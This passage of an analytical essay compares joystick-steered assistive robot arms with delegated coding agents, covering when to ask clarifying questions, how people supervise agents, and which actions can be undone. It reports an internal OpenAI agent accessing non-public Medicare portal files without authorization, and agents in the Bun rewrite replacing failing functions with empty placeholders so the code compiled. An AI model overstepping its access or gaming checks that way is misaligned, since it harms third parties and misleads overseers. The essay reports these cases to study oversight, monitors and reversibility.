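and the arm takes the action with the lowest Q. The sum runs over all candidate goals g. P(g) is the probability of a goal, C(a, g) is the immediate cost of the action if the user has that goal, and x′ is the situation after the action. V(x′, g) is the lowest possible cost of finishing from there for an assistant that knows the goal is g.

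Hindsight optimization computes the last term as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. A real assistant may still be unsure then, and an exact calculation would account for that, but it is intractable for an arm that moves continuously. Because hindsight optimization assumes the best case, its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high, but it can be far too low.

Suppose the agent in the export task used this rule. It is 70% sure that the developer would accept a background job, and building the wrong repair would cost the developer 120 minutes. Counting only the costs that come from not knowing the goal, the rule would compare three options:

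- Building the background job now costs 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes on average.
- Asking costs 5 minutes of the developer's time.
- Waiting for one minute costs 1 minute.

Under this rule, the agent chooses as if it will know the goal after the next step, whatever that step is. Waiting therefore seems to provide the same knowledge as asking, with a fifth of the penalty. A minute later the developer has sent nothing and the probabilities haven't changed, so the rule selects waiting again, and the agent would never build anything or ask.

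The arm doesn't have this problem because the user's next push usually arrives. Javdani and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that users provide input at all times, so the arm gains information without seeking it. When two goals call for different movements, the user's push also tends to favour one of them. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that the rule performs poorly when an assistant has to gather information itself. An assistant working on a delegated task has to do this.

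Another simplification in the experiments suits agents better. The software estimated the remaining cost for each goal as if the user would stop steering and the robot would finish alone. This is roughly what happens when a developer delegates a task, except that the agent has to finish without knowing the goal.

### Making the person's next move more informative

A robot arm could gather information about the user's goal by moving its hand to a place where the user would push in clearly different directions for different goals. Javdani and colleagues decided against this, partly because earlier work suggested that people find it frustrating when a system treats them as a source of answers. Gopinath and Argall's button is less intrusive because it leaves the hand where it is and changes only which movements the user controls.

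It selects the mode in which steering would best separate the goal probabilities, by giving each dimension this score:

score = ½ × (highest probability × sum of the differences between all pairs × lead of the first over the second) + ½ × (how quickly the probabilities drift apart if the movement continues)

Suppose two cups stand side by side. If a sideways movement would change the probabilities from 50/50 to 80/20, the first bracket is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.29. Lowering the hand would leave the probabilities at 50/50, so the first bracket is zero. The software therefore selects the mode for sideways movement. This is in effect a question about which cup the user wants, and the user answers it by steering, which they would have done anyway.

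The robot helped only slightly more when people had the button. Its average weight in the blend was 0.27 with the button and 0.25 without it, not a significant difference. Most of the eight participants preferred having the button, but only four found it more user-friendly. Gopinath and Argall suspect that people were put off by the 2 to 2.5 second wait while the software calculated, and by not understanding why the robot had picked a mode.

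Agents could use this idea in their approval prompts. If the request for a new package in the export task had explained that the package was for emailing customers a link instead of starting the download immediately, the developer's click would have been evidence about the repair. Reading the explanation would take the developer a few seconds, and a click from a developer who didn't read it would still not be evidence.

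### When a question is worth its cost

If no useful evidence will arrive by itself, the agent has to compare the cost of asking with the risk of guessing. If p is the probability that its reading is right, and an answer would settle the matter, it should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Suppose an agent is 70% sure which repair the developer wants, and asking takes 5 minutes. If the developer would notice the wrong repair before releasing it and could fix it in 10 minutes, the expected loss from acting is 3 minutes, so the agent should act. If the wrong version would reach customers and take the developer 120 minutes to sort out, the expected loss is 36 minutes, so the agent should ask. People seem to make a similar trade-off, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) describes their clarification questions as balancing caution against the pressure to act.

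The 70% is itself an estimate, and the table shows what happens if the true probability is different.

| True probability that the reading is right | Expected loss from acting if a mistake costs 10 minutes | Expected loss from acting if a mistake costs 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 minutes, so ask | 72 minutes, so ask |
| 70% | 3 minutes, so act | 36 minutes, so ask |
| 97% | 0.3 minutes, so act | 3.6 minutes, so act |

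When a mistake would waste little time, an agent that is 70% confident but right only 40% of the time should ask, but acting loses only one more minute on average than asking. When a mistake would waste a lot of time, an agent that is 97% confident but right only 70% of the time acts and loses 36 minutes on average, while asking would have taken 5. An underconfident agent wastes at most 5 minutes on an unnecessary question. The main concern is therefore overconfidence when a mistake would waste a lot of time.

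The confidence at which the agent should stop asking and act also rises, from 50% when a wrong guess would waste ten minutes to about 96% when it would waste two hours. This is a problem for methods with a fixed threshold. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the model rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its next action, and must ask once the rating reaches a set value. The model is also prompted to consider whether any valid option would satisfy the user, which should prevent some pointless questions. But the set value doesn't change with the amount of time a wrong guess would waste.

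*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with a more general form of the calculation above. A language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, then estimates how much each possible answer to a question would improve its final choice. It asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The researchers tested this on flight recommendations, online shopping and a guessing game that mixed low and high stakes, with 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. The method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned only the alternatives for each condition.

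The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In the guessing game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored 0. The method had the correct penalty for each question, so it probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The models' stated probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, and an error about a disease was penalized ten times as heavily.

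A question may also be unnecessary because the user will correct the result anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* accounts for this by comparing the value of asking with the value of acting and then perhaps being corrected. In a test with ambiguous factual questions and a small language model, this method asked fewer clarifying questions when simulated users could correct its answers, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method tested.

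This makes sense for a chatbot, where correcting a reply takes the user about as long as answering a clarifying question would have. In a delegated task, the user can correct the agent only after it has finished the whole repair, which may then be hard to undo, so the same calculation favours asking more often.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The method asked all its questions before it started to cook, as an agent would have to if the user were about to leave. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask in these tasks, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, so some of its advantage must come from how it used the answers,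 not only from when it asked.

More reasoning doesn't seem to make a model better at this decision. When researchers raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini above the low setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers think it used the extra effort to compose a better answer to the question as it had understood it.

### Starting with the work every reading needs

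An agent can hedge much as the arm did when it turned the fork before it knew which bite the user wanted. All three repairs for the slow export require the agent to find the cause, reproduce the timeout with a large customer's orders and write a test that fails when the export is too slow. The agent could ask which repair the developer wants, then do this work while the developer is reading email, so that waiting for an answer wouldn't delay it. Or it could do the work first, in case the project's notes show which repair to make.

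The second plan is risky if the agent drifts into work that depends on the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple bound:

value of an answer now ≤ value of the same answer at the start × (1 − share of the steps so far that depend on it)

If the agent has taken ten steps and none depends on the choice of repair, an answer about which repair to make can still be worth as much as at the start. If six of those steps depend on the choice, the answer is worth at most 40% as much.

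To test how quickly the value falls, they gave agents the missing information at fixed points during 84 tasks from the set that Pu and colleagues had shortened. For the tasks that combine online tools, the table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Each point is given as a percentage of the steps the agent needed with the full instruction.

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instruction |
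|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| An input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

Learning the goal early was almost as good as having it at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. Learning an input was less valuable to begin with, and its value fell more gradually. Each kind of information had only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

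These agents also weren't hedging, because they didn't know more information was coming and had no reason to put off the steps that depended on it. An agent that deliberately kept to the work shared by all the possible goals might be able to ask later without losing much.

Gulati and colleagues ran agents through 100 sessions each of simulated office work and let them decide when to ask questions. The agents asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

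*SWE-Clar* has agents ask all their questions before they start building. Its 100 tasks come from real freelance software jobs that paid at least $4,000 each. After questioning the simulated client, GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test on 67% of tasks, the best result of nine models. In the real conversations behind these jobs, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. That supports asking early, but an agent that can ask only at the start may miss requirements like the 31% that came up later.

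Hedging fails when the possible goals require different next steps. An agent told to "clean up the old test files" can find the folder without knowing which goal the user has in mind, but its next step depends on whether the user wants the files deleted, archived or made to run again. The arm has the same problem when its hand is halfway between two cups, but it can stay still for a moment until the user pushes the joystick, while the agent has to ask or guess.

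An agent working on software can carry out two readings on separate copies and let the developer choose, which a robot arm with a single hand cannot do. But the number of copies doubles with each independent yes-or-no choice, so three choices would need eight copies, and the developer would have to compare them.

*CONTRA* uses a small version of this to test whether a question matters. A model writes three programs for each of two plausible answers, and the method runs all six on the same set of at least seven inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two programs for one answer agree on an output and at least two for the other agree on a different output. Requiring agreement reduces the risk that a single faulty program makes two equivalent answers look different.

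Averaged over four models, 45% of the questions the method asked were on the benchmark's list of necessary questions, and it asked 38% of the questions on that list. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 41%, compared with 27% for the best alternative. In a test with GPT-5-mini, leaving out the comparison of programs lowered the share of the method's questions that were necessary from 36% to 28%, but raised the share of listed questions it asked from 35% to 39%. Comparing the programs therefore prevents some unnecessary questions but also discards a few the agent should have asked.

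### Interruptions and careless answers

One objection to asking so often is that people delegate work so that they can do something else, and questions interrupt them. Answering may take only a minute, but getting back into the other task can take much longer, and someone who wants to return to it may answer carelessly.

The calculation can include the interruption. If a question takes 20 minutes of the developer's concentration instead of 5, asking is still better than an expected loss of 36 minutes. But if a mistake loses only 60 minutes, the expected loss is 18 and the agent should act. The size of the interruption is hard to estimate. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, which they call a simplification. The tenth question of the afternoon probably annoys people more than the first, and three questions in one message probably disrupt them less than three separate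 interruptions.

Careless answers make questions less useful, but if a mistake would waste a lot of time, asking is worthwhile even when the answers are fairly unreliable. Suppose there are only two readings and the developer picks the right one 90% of the time. If a mistake wastes 120 minutes, asking takes an average of 5 + 0.1 × 120 = 17 minutes, including time lost to mistakes, which is less than half the average loss from acting. Asking stops being worthwhile when the developer is right less than about 74% of the time, barely better than the agent's own guess. Smaller mistakes leave less room for wrong answers. If a mistake wastes 20 minutes, acting loses 6 minutes on average, while asking loses 5 if the answers are always right and 7 if they are right 90% of the time.

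How an agent phrases a question probably affects how good the answer is. For someone reading email, "Do customers need the file immediately?" is easier to answer than a question about background jobs. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which information most affects whether a coding task succeeds and which questions users can answer, and uses both to train agents to ask questions. However, there is little evidence about distracted people. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests its method with an inattentive user, but that user is simulated.

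Dong and colleagues also argue that users should be free to decline a question. An agent can make this easy by saying what it will do if it gets no reply, such as keeping the download immediate. This is sensible when a mistake would waste ten minutes. But a developer who doesn't reply may not have seen the message, so their silence is hardly evidence that the agent's interpretation is right. If a mistake would waste two hours, the agent should finish the work that every repair needs and leave the choice open until the developer comes back.

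## Steering throughout a task and delegating it

A developer who leaves an agent to work alone may come back to a question, a finished repair, or an hour of work built on a mistake. Someone steering an assistive arm watches it the whole time, so they rarely discover a mistake that late. The damage from a wrong guess about the goal depends heavily on how soon a person notices it and how easily they can correct it.

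### Correcting an arm while it moves

In shared autonomy, the user corrects the robot arm with the same joystick they use to steer it. If the arm drifts toward the wrong cup, they push the joystick the other way and see almost at once whether the correction worked.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) gave 24 people two more ways to correct a robot arm as they used it to grasp objects. The robot's plan influenced only the direction of movement, while the joystick set the speed, except very close to the object. The arm moved only while the user was using the joystick, at up to 0.1 metres per second. For part of the study, people could also turn a dial at any moment to change *a*, the robot's weight in the blending formula.

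Pulling back on the stick, releasing it and turning the dial have different effects. Suppose the arm is heading for a cup straight ahead, a is 0.8, and the user pulls the stick all the way back. The robot's forward command has a weight of 0.8 and the user's backward command a weight of 0.2, so the hand keeps moving forward. The user can stop it by releasing the stick, or reverse it by turning the dial below 0.5 and then pulling back. Releasing the stick stops the arm even when a is 1 and the robot alone chooses the direction.

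A user who sees a mistake may still be unable to fix it. In the feeding study, the fork kept moving back, but users knew within a second or so that a nudge had failed and could try something else.

### Correcting an agent between its steps

A developer can first correct a coding agent when it presents a plan for approval. In the export task, the plan might read, "Move the export to a background job and email the customer a link." A developer who wants an immediate download can reject this before the agent edits any files. But a plan can't include choices that come up later, such as whether to add a software package that the agent discovers halfway through that it needs.

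Permission prompts are the nearest equivalent to an arm that moves only while the joystick is in use, because the agent can't take the next step until the developer agrees. However, the developer has to agree before seeing any effect, and sees only one step. The arm's user can see the hand approaching the wrong cup, but a request to install a package may look reasonable to the developer even if the agent is attempting a different repair from the one they wanted.

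The developer can also send a message during the run. Some agents already accept such guidance, so Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) overstate the problem in *Revisable by Design* when they argue that users of current agents can only wait for a result that may be wrong or interrupt and lose all progress. But their proposal addresses a real difficulty, which is what an agent should do with work that a new message has made wrong. Their program checks for messages after every step. When one arrives, it finds the earliest action with lasting outside effects that conflicts with the new instruction, undoes what it can from that point, and replans the rest.

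Zhai and his co-authors tested this in 1,008 runs on simulated tasks such as planning an event, using the language model DeepSeek-V3. The results were about as good as when the agent started over, and the agent threw away 14.6 times fewer steps. But the test delivered each correction automatically, so it measured how well an agent uses a correction, not whether a person would notice the problem in time to send one. The tasks had 12 to 15 steps, which an agent taking one step every five seconds would finish in about a minute.

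An agent may also lose track of a correction, as agents often did with stated requirements in the coding tests by Raghavendra and colleagues. So the developer who types "keep the download immediate" during a run still has to check the result.

The developer's last chance to steer the agent is the review at the end. The developer can then see every change, but the agent has already built later changes on earlier ones.

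### How far a mistake gets

A rough formula shows why the timing of a correction matters so much:

extent of a mistake = speed of action × time until someone stops it

The table applies this to an arm with a top speed of 0.1 metres per second and to an agent assumed to take one action every five seconds.

| Situation | Time until someone stops it | Extent of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's user lets go of the joystick | 1 second | 10 cm |
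| The developer watches the agent and interrupts | 30 seconds | 6 actions |
| The developer looks in every ten minutes | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 120 actions |
| The developer comes back after two hours | Up to 2 hours | Up to 1,440 actions |

Centimetres can't be compared directly with actions, and moving ten centimetres is enough to knock over a glass or push a fork into someone's cheek. Many of an agent's 1,440 actions would only read files or run tests. But if the agent settles on the background job at action 50, it may carry out the remaining 1,390 actions competently and still deliver the wrong repair. If a mistake is equally likely to start at any point in the two hours, an average of 720 actions will follow it.

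How quickly a person can correct a robot or an agent depends on whether they steer it throughout the task or delegate the task to it. A robot vacuum in an empty house can spread a spill across the floor for an hour, while a developer who watches every edit can stop an agent within seconds. The lessons from joystick-controlled robot arms about quick correction therefore apply to agents only to the extent that people watch them.

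### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports turn length as one measure of how closely people supervise Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, or nine actions at the pace assumed above. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then declined somewhat.

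By this measure, a two-hour unattended run was rare. But counting turns gives little weight to long ones, since a 45-minute turn counts only once even though it contains as much working time as 60 median turns. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, not agents that scripts start on a schedule. And a short turn doesn't mean anyone was watching, because the agent may have finished in 45 seconds while the developer was reading email.

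Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people still oversee the agent as they gain experience, but they do it by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than by approving each step.

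This is plausible, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up earlier. We also can't tell whether experienced users were monitoring the agent during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

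The reasons people give for interrupting suggest that some correct agents much as they would correct a robotic arm. A language-model analysis of 500,000 interruptions attributed 32% to people supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% were to change the requirements, though some people may change their minds only after seeing the result.

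Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Agents rarely ask in experiments, and features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan first, may account for part of the difference. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and the figures don't measure how often it failed to ask when it should have.

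People supervise agents least on the hardest tasks. Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably overestimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Approving every action is impractical for long tasks. An agent that acts every five seconds would make 1,440 requests in a two-hour run, and a developer who spent three seconds on each would spend 72 minutes approving them. According to a later study by Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If the agent acted at that rate for half of those hours, it would make 7,200 requests a week, more than most people could read carefully.

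There is little independent evidence about approval habits. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, thinks "confirmation fatigue" is real and expects that making people click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. This is his informed opinion; he doesn't present measurements. Anthropic likewise advises against requiring approval for every action, because this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that position, but the arithmetic supports it.

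### Difficult tasks and long absences

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that each model can complete with a 50% success rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. Length here means how long a skilled person would need, so it indicates how difficult the task is, which is easy to confuse with how long the agent runs. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

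An agent with a five-hour horizon fails half the tasks that would take a person five hours, and it may finish such a task in 20 minutes. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the agent works or how long a person can safely leave it alone.

The horizon still matters for supervision because it indicates how much work an agent might complete between a person's checks. A developer who spends five hours repairing the export by hand makes every choice, and may realize in the third hour that customers need their file immediately. An agent that does the job in 20 minutes, at one action every five seconds, takes only 240 actions, but it makes all the choices, so the developer misses the chance to discover what they want along the way.

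Anthropic sees the gap between METR's figures and the short turns in its own data as one sign that models could handle more independence than people give them. Among its staff, it reports, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But METR's tasks have no human interaction and no real consequences. With real users, some turns are short because the person has information the agent needs, so the gap doesn't show that people are too cautious.

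### One engineer and 64 agents

A software project from May 2026 shows how one person can supervise work that is produced too fast to read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

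Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days. Each was a loop in which one copy of Claude did a piece of work, at least two others looked for faults, and the first or another copy applied the fixes. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At one line a second, he would have needed about 22 minutes to read one minute's output. In the busiest hour, the agents saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds.

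Sumner put much of his effort into the instructions. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, agents began using commands that interfered with one another's work. He had the workflow changed to forbid those commands, then resumed the run.

A later mistake resembles the failures with vague instructions. Sumner wanted the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours. This instruction changed how the copies reviewed all later work, whereas a nudge of a joystick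 corrects only one movement. A bad instruction would have spread just as widely.

Accounts seem to differ on how closely Sumner watched the agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main translation as letting the agents run and waiting about two days. Sumner writes that he monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading their output to look for problems. Both can be true, because he could have read samples of the output without following every change. He also had to sleep, and the agents worked at night, saving 306 sets of changes between 2 and 3 a.m. on 6 May.

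Before merging the new version, Sumner waited until every existing test passed on all six supported platforms, and checked that the tests were really running. On each of three platforms for which Bun gives figures, the tests made more than a million checks. They still missed 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the old code used up to 2,048. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects reached.

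Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year, and that running the agents cost around $165,000. Nobody can check the time estimate, but the result is in use. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files, including some from Bun.

This project suited light supervision unusually well because the goal was clear. The new program had to behave like the old one, the old code was there for comparison, and the tests didn't depend on the programming language. The developer with the slow export, by contrast, had no existing program that showed the right repair. The Bun port is good evidence that one person can supervise a great deal of fast work when machines can check whether the goal has been met, but much weaker evidence about agents that have to work out what the goal is.

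### An intrusion found weeks later

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
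|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during a review of past agent activity. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, it began that review partly because its systems had gained unauthorized access in July to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the July incident, the intrusion might have gone undetected for longer.

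The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

The political consequences were larger. OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologized to members of parliament, and in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), one was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government also plans a new regulator and is considering an offence of failing to prevent such incidents. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards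 and criminal penalties* reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The case shows how much longer detection can take when nobody is watching. A joystick user would have seen within a second that an arm was going somewhere it shouldn't, whereas OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect what its agent had done. The case is weak evidence of how often ordinary users' agents do similar things, because this agent was part of OpenAI's own testing and lacked some of the safeguards in its public products.

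A long delay like this has a different effect from the two-hour absence in the table above. It kept the agency from fixing its portal and OpenAI from correcting whatever had led the agent there, but the agent wasn't adding thousands of actions to its mistake all summer, since the access took place within about an hour. Faster monitoring at OpenAI would have shortened only part of the delay, because the company took about another month to inform the agency after recording the incident, and its email then sat unread for almost 36 hours.

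### Whether tests and monitors can replace a watching person

One could object that an agent doesn't need constant human input, because tests can check the result, logs record every action, and automated monitors can examine each step as fast as the agent takes it. A robotic arm's user has to watch because no test suite can check whether the fork has landed on the right piece of food.

Tests are the strongest part of this reply, as the Bun port shows. They can run thousands of times a day, but a test checks only what somebody thought to put in it. In the export task, none of the existing tests covered whether customers needed their file immediately. If the agent writes a new test for the background job, it will confirm only that the job works. Tests are therefore better at finding mistakes in how an agent pursued a goal than at finding a mistaken goal.

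Logs help people reconstruct what an agent did, but someone or something has to read them. OpenAI's records were complete enough to reveal the Medicare intrusion in August, but they hadn't alerted anyone in June.

Automated monitors work faster than people and could have raised the alarm sooner. A monitor that examines every action can stop the first harmful one, while a developer who returns after two hours may find 1,440 actions to sort through. Anthropic offers an "auto mode" in which an automated check handles much of the approval. Willison prefers this to constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have let the action through in 11% of the test cases he discusses. If each harmful action independently has an 11% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one of five gets through is about 44%.

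A monitor also needs a standard to apply. The reviewing copies of Claude in the Bun project found memory errors that the compiler had accepted, but Sumner had to notice the suspicious workarounds before he could tell the reviewers to reject them. The standard for harmful commands, such as one that deletes a shared database, is often clear enough to write down in advance. But the choice between an immediate download and an emailed link depends on what the developer wants, and a monitor that reads the same two sentences as the agent may make the same guess.

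Another argument is that software can pause better than an arm can. An arm stops when the user lets go, but if it is holding a spoonful of soup in front of someone's mouth, it can't stay there for long. An agent can stop between any two actions and resume the next day with its files intact. But pausing doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email, and colleagues may change the files in the meantime.

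Pauses also have to come at the right time. If the agent stopped every ten minutes in a two-hour run, the developer would be interrupted 11 times and, at five minutes each, spend 55 minutes responding. A single pause just before the first edit that depends on the choice of repair would take five minutes and let the developer reject the wrong repair before the agent built on it. But the agent has to identify the repair as a choice, and it has no reason to pause there if it treats the background job as the obvious repair.

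## Which actions can be undone

Many developers worry less about an agent's mistakes because they keep their code under version control, which can restore earlier versions of files. If the agent picks the wrong repair for the slow export, the developer discards its edits and starts again. A person whose robot arm has knocked over a glass of water can't undo the spill. Version control can undo most of what a coding agent does, but it can't undo a few kinds of action that can do far more harm than all the others combined.

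Robots and agents differ in degree here, since most of an arm's movements can also be undone. A hand that has moved 10 cm toward the wrong cup can move back in a second or two, though this tries the user's patience a little. The movements that can't be undone are usually those that end in contact, such as spilling soup or jabbing someone's cheek. An agent can likewise read and edit files for a long time without lasting effect, and then do something that has one, such as changing a live database or sending an email.

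### What version control keeps

Git, the most widely used version control system, stores a project's history as a series of commits, each a saved version of every file that Git tracks. In the export task, the agent edits four files. If the developer committed their own work before the run, one command restores all four. If the agent has committed its edits, another command adds a commit that reverses them.

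Git tracks only the files that someone has added to it. Most projects also contain untracked files, such as those holding passwords, local settings, or sample data too large or too private to share. If the agent told to "clean up the old test files" deletes a folder of sample orders that a colleague wrote by hand and never added, Git has no copy to restore. It also has no record of anything outside the project, such as the shop's live database or an email to a customer.

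Even for tracked files, an undo command may not do what people expect. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested several such commands on small sample projects. They undid commits with a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back one step and leaves the files as they are. After an ordinary commit, this restored everything they measured. But if the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the soft reset did not restore Git's record that a merge was in progress. The files looked right, but the next commit would have been recorded as an ordinary edit. In another test, a colleague had committed after the agent, so the reset removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place.

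### Snapshots, transactions and compensating actions

A snapshot is a copy of a whole disk or database at one moment, so it includes files that Git doesn't track. Restoring it also erases every change made since. If a shop takes a snapshot at 2 a.m. and an agent damages the database at 11 p.m., restoring the snapshot repairs the damage but loses 21 hours of orders.

Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this with a text file that an agent edited before a second writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

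A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A program can roll back the changes until it commits the transaction, which helps if an agent hits an error halfway through moving stock from one warehouse to another. After the commit, the rollback command does nothing. In tests with SQLite, a small database program, the tool committed each update before the agent could see the result, so a later rollback could not undo it. Waghmare and Sufi could still reverse an update if they had saved the old values first. They wrote the reversal to change a row only if nobody else had changed it since the update, and it worked as intended.

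Some actions have no exact reverse, but a compensating action can offset them, as a refund offsets a payment. The idea comes from database research of the 1980s, in which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long job into short transactions and pairing each with one that compensates for it, a scheme they called a saga. If a program books a flight and a hotel and then can't get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

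Compensation usually leaves some effects of the original action in place. An airline may keep a fee when a booking is cancelled, and a customer who was charged twice may have been unable to pay the rent before the refund arrived. A correction sent after a mistaken email reaches people who have already read the first one and may have acted on it. Disclosed data is the hardest case because, although a company can change a leaked password, it can't make people forget a customer's medical history.

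### Four classes of action and a ratio

Zhai and colleagues based their April 2026 theory on these differences. They sort actions into four classes by how each action affects the world outside the agent's context. Their program lets a user revise an instruction while the agent works.

| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
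| Reversible | A second action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete again |
| Compensable | No exact reverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Sending an email, booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

When a new instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done, the class of that action determines how much is lost by changing course. For the first two classes, the loss is little or nothing. For a compensable action, some loss is unavoidable, and after an irreversible one the agent can no longer fully satisfy the new instruction. A better model wouldn't help, because the loss comes from what has already happened.

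Experiments by Zhai and colleagues suggest how much compensation recovers. A language model scored each finished task from 1 to 5. Agents that had the revised instruction from the start averaged 3.79, and agents that ignored the revision averaged 1.99. Agents that received it partway through and compensated for the first conflicting action averaged 3.07, closing about 60% of the gap. But agents that had to change course took more steps, which gave them more chances to make unrelated mistakes, so irreversibility can't account for all of the remaining gap.

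They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

reversibility ratio = available tools in the first two classes / all available tools

Zhai and colleagues claim that if an agent takes n actions, the expected number with unavoidable costs is at least (1 − ratio) × n, where 1 − ratio is the share of its tools that are compensable or irreversible. This follows only if those tools account for at least that share of the agent's actions. Agents often spend most of a run reading, so the actual number can be far lower.

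### Seventeen safe actions and three others

Suppose the agent cleaning up the old test files takes 20 actions. The last column gives the assumed cost of correcting each one if it was a mistake.

| Action | Number | How to put it right | Cost of each mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
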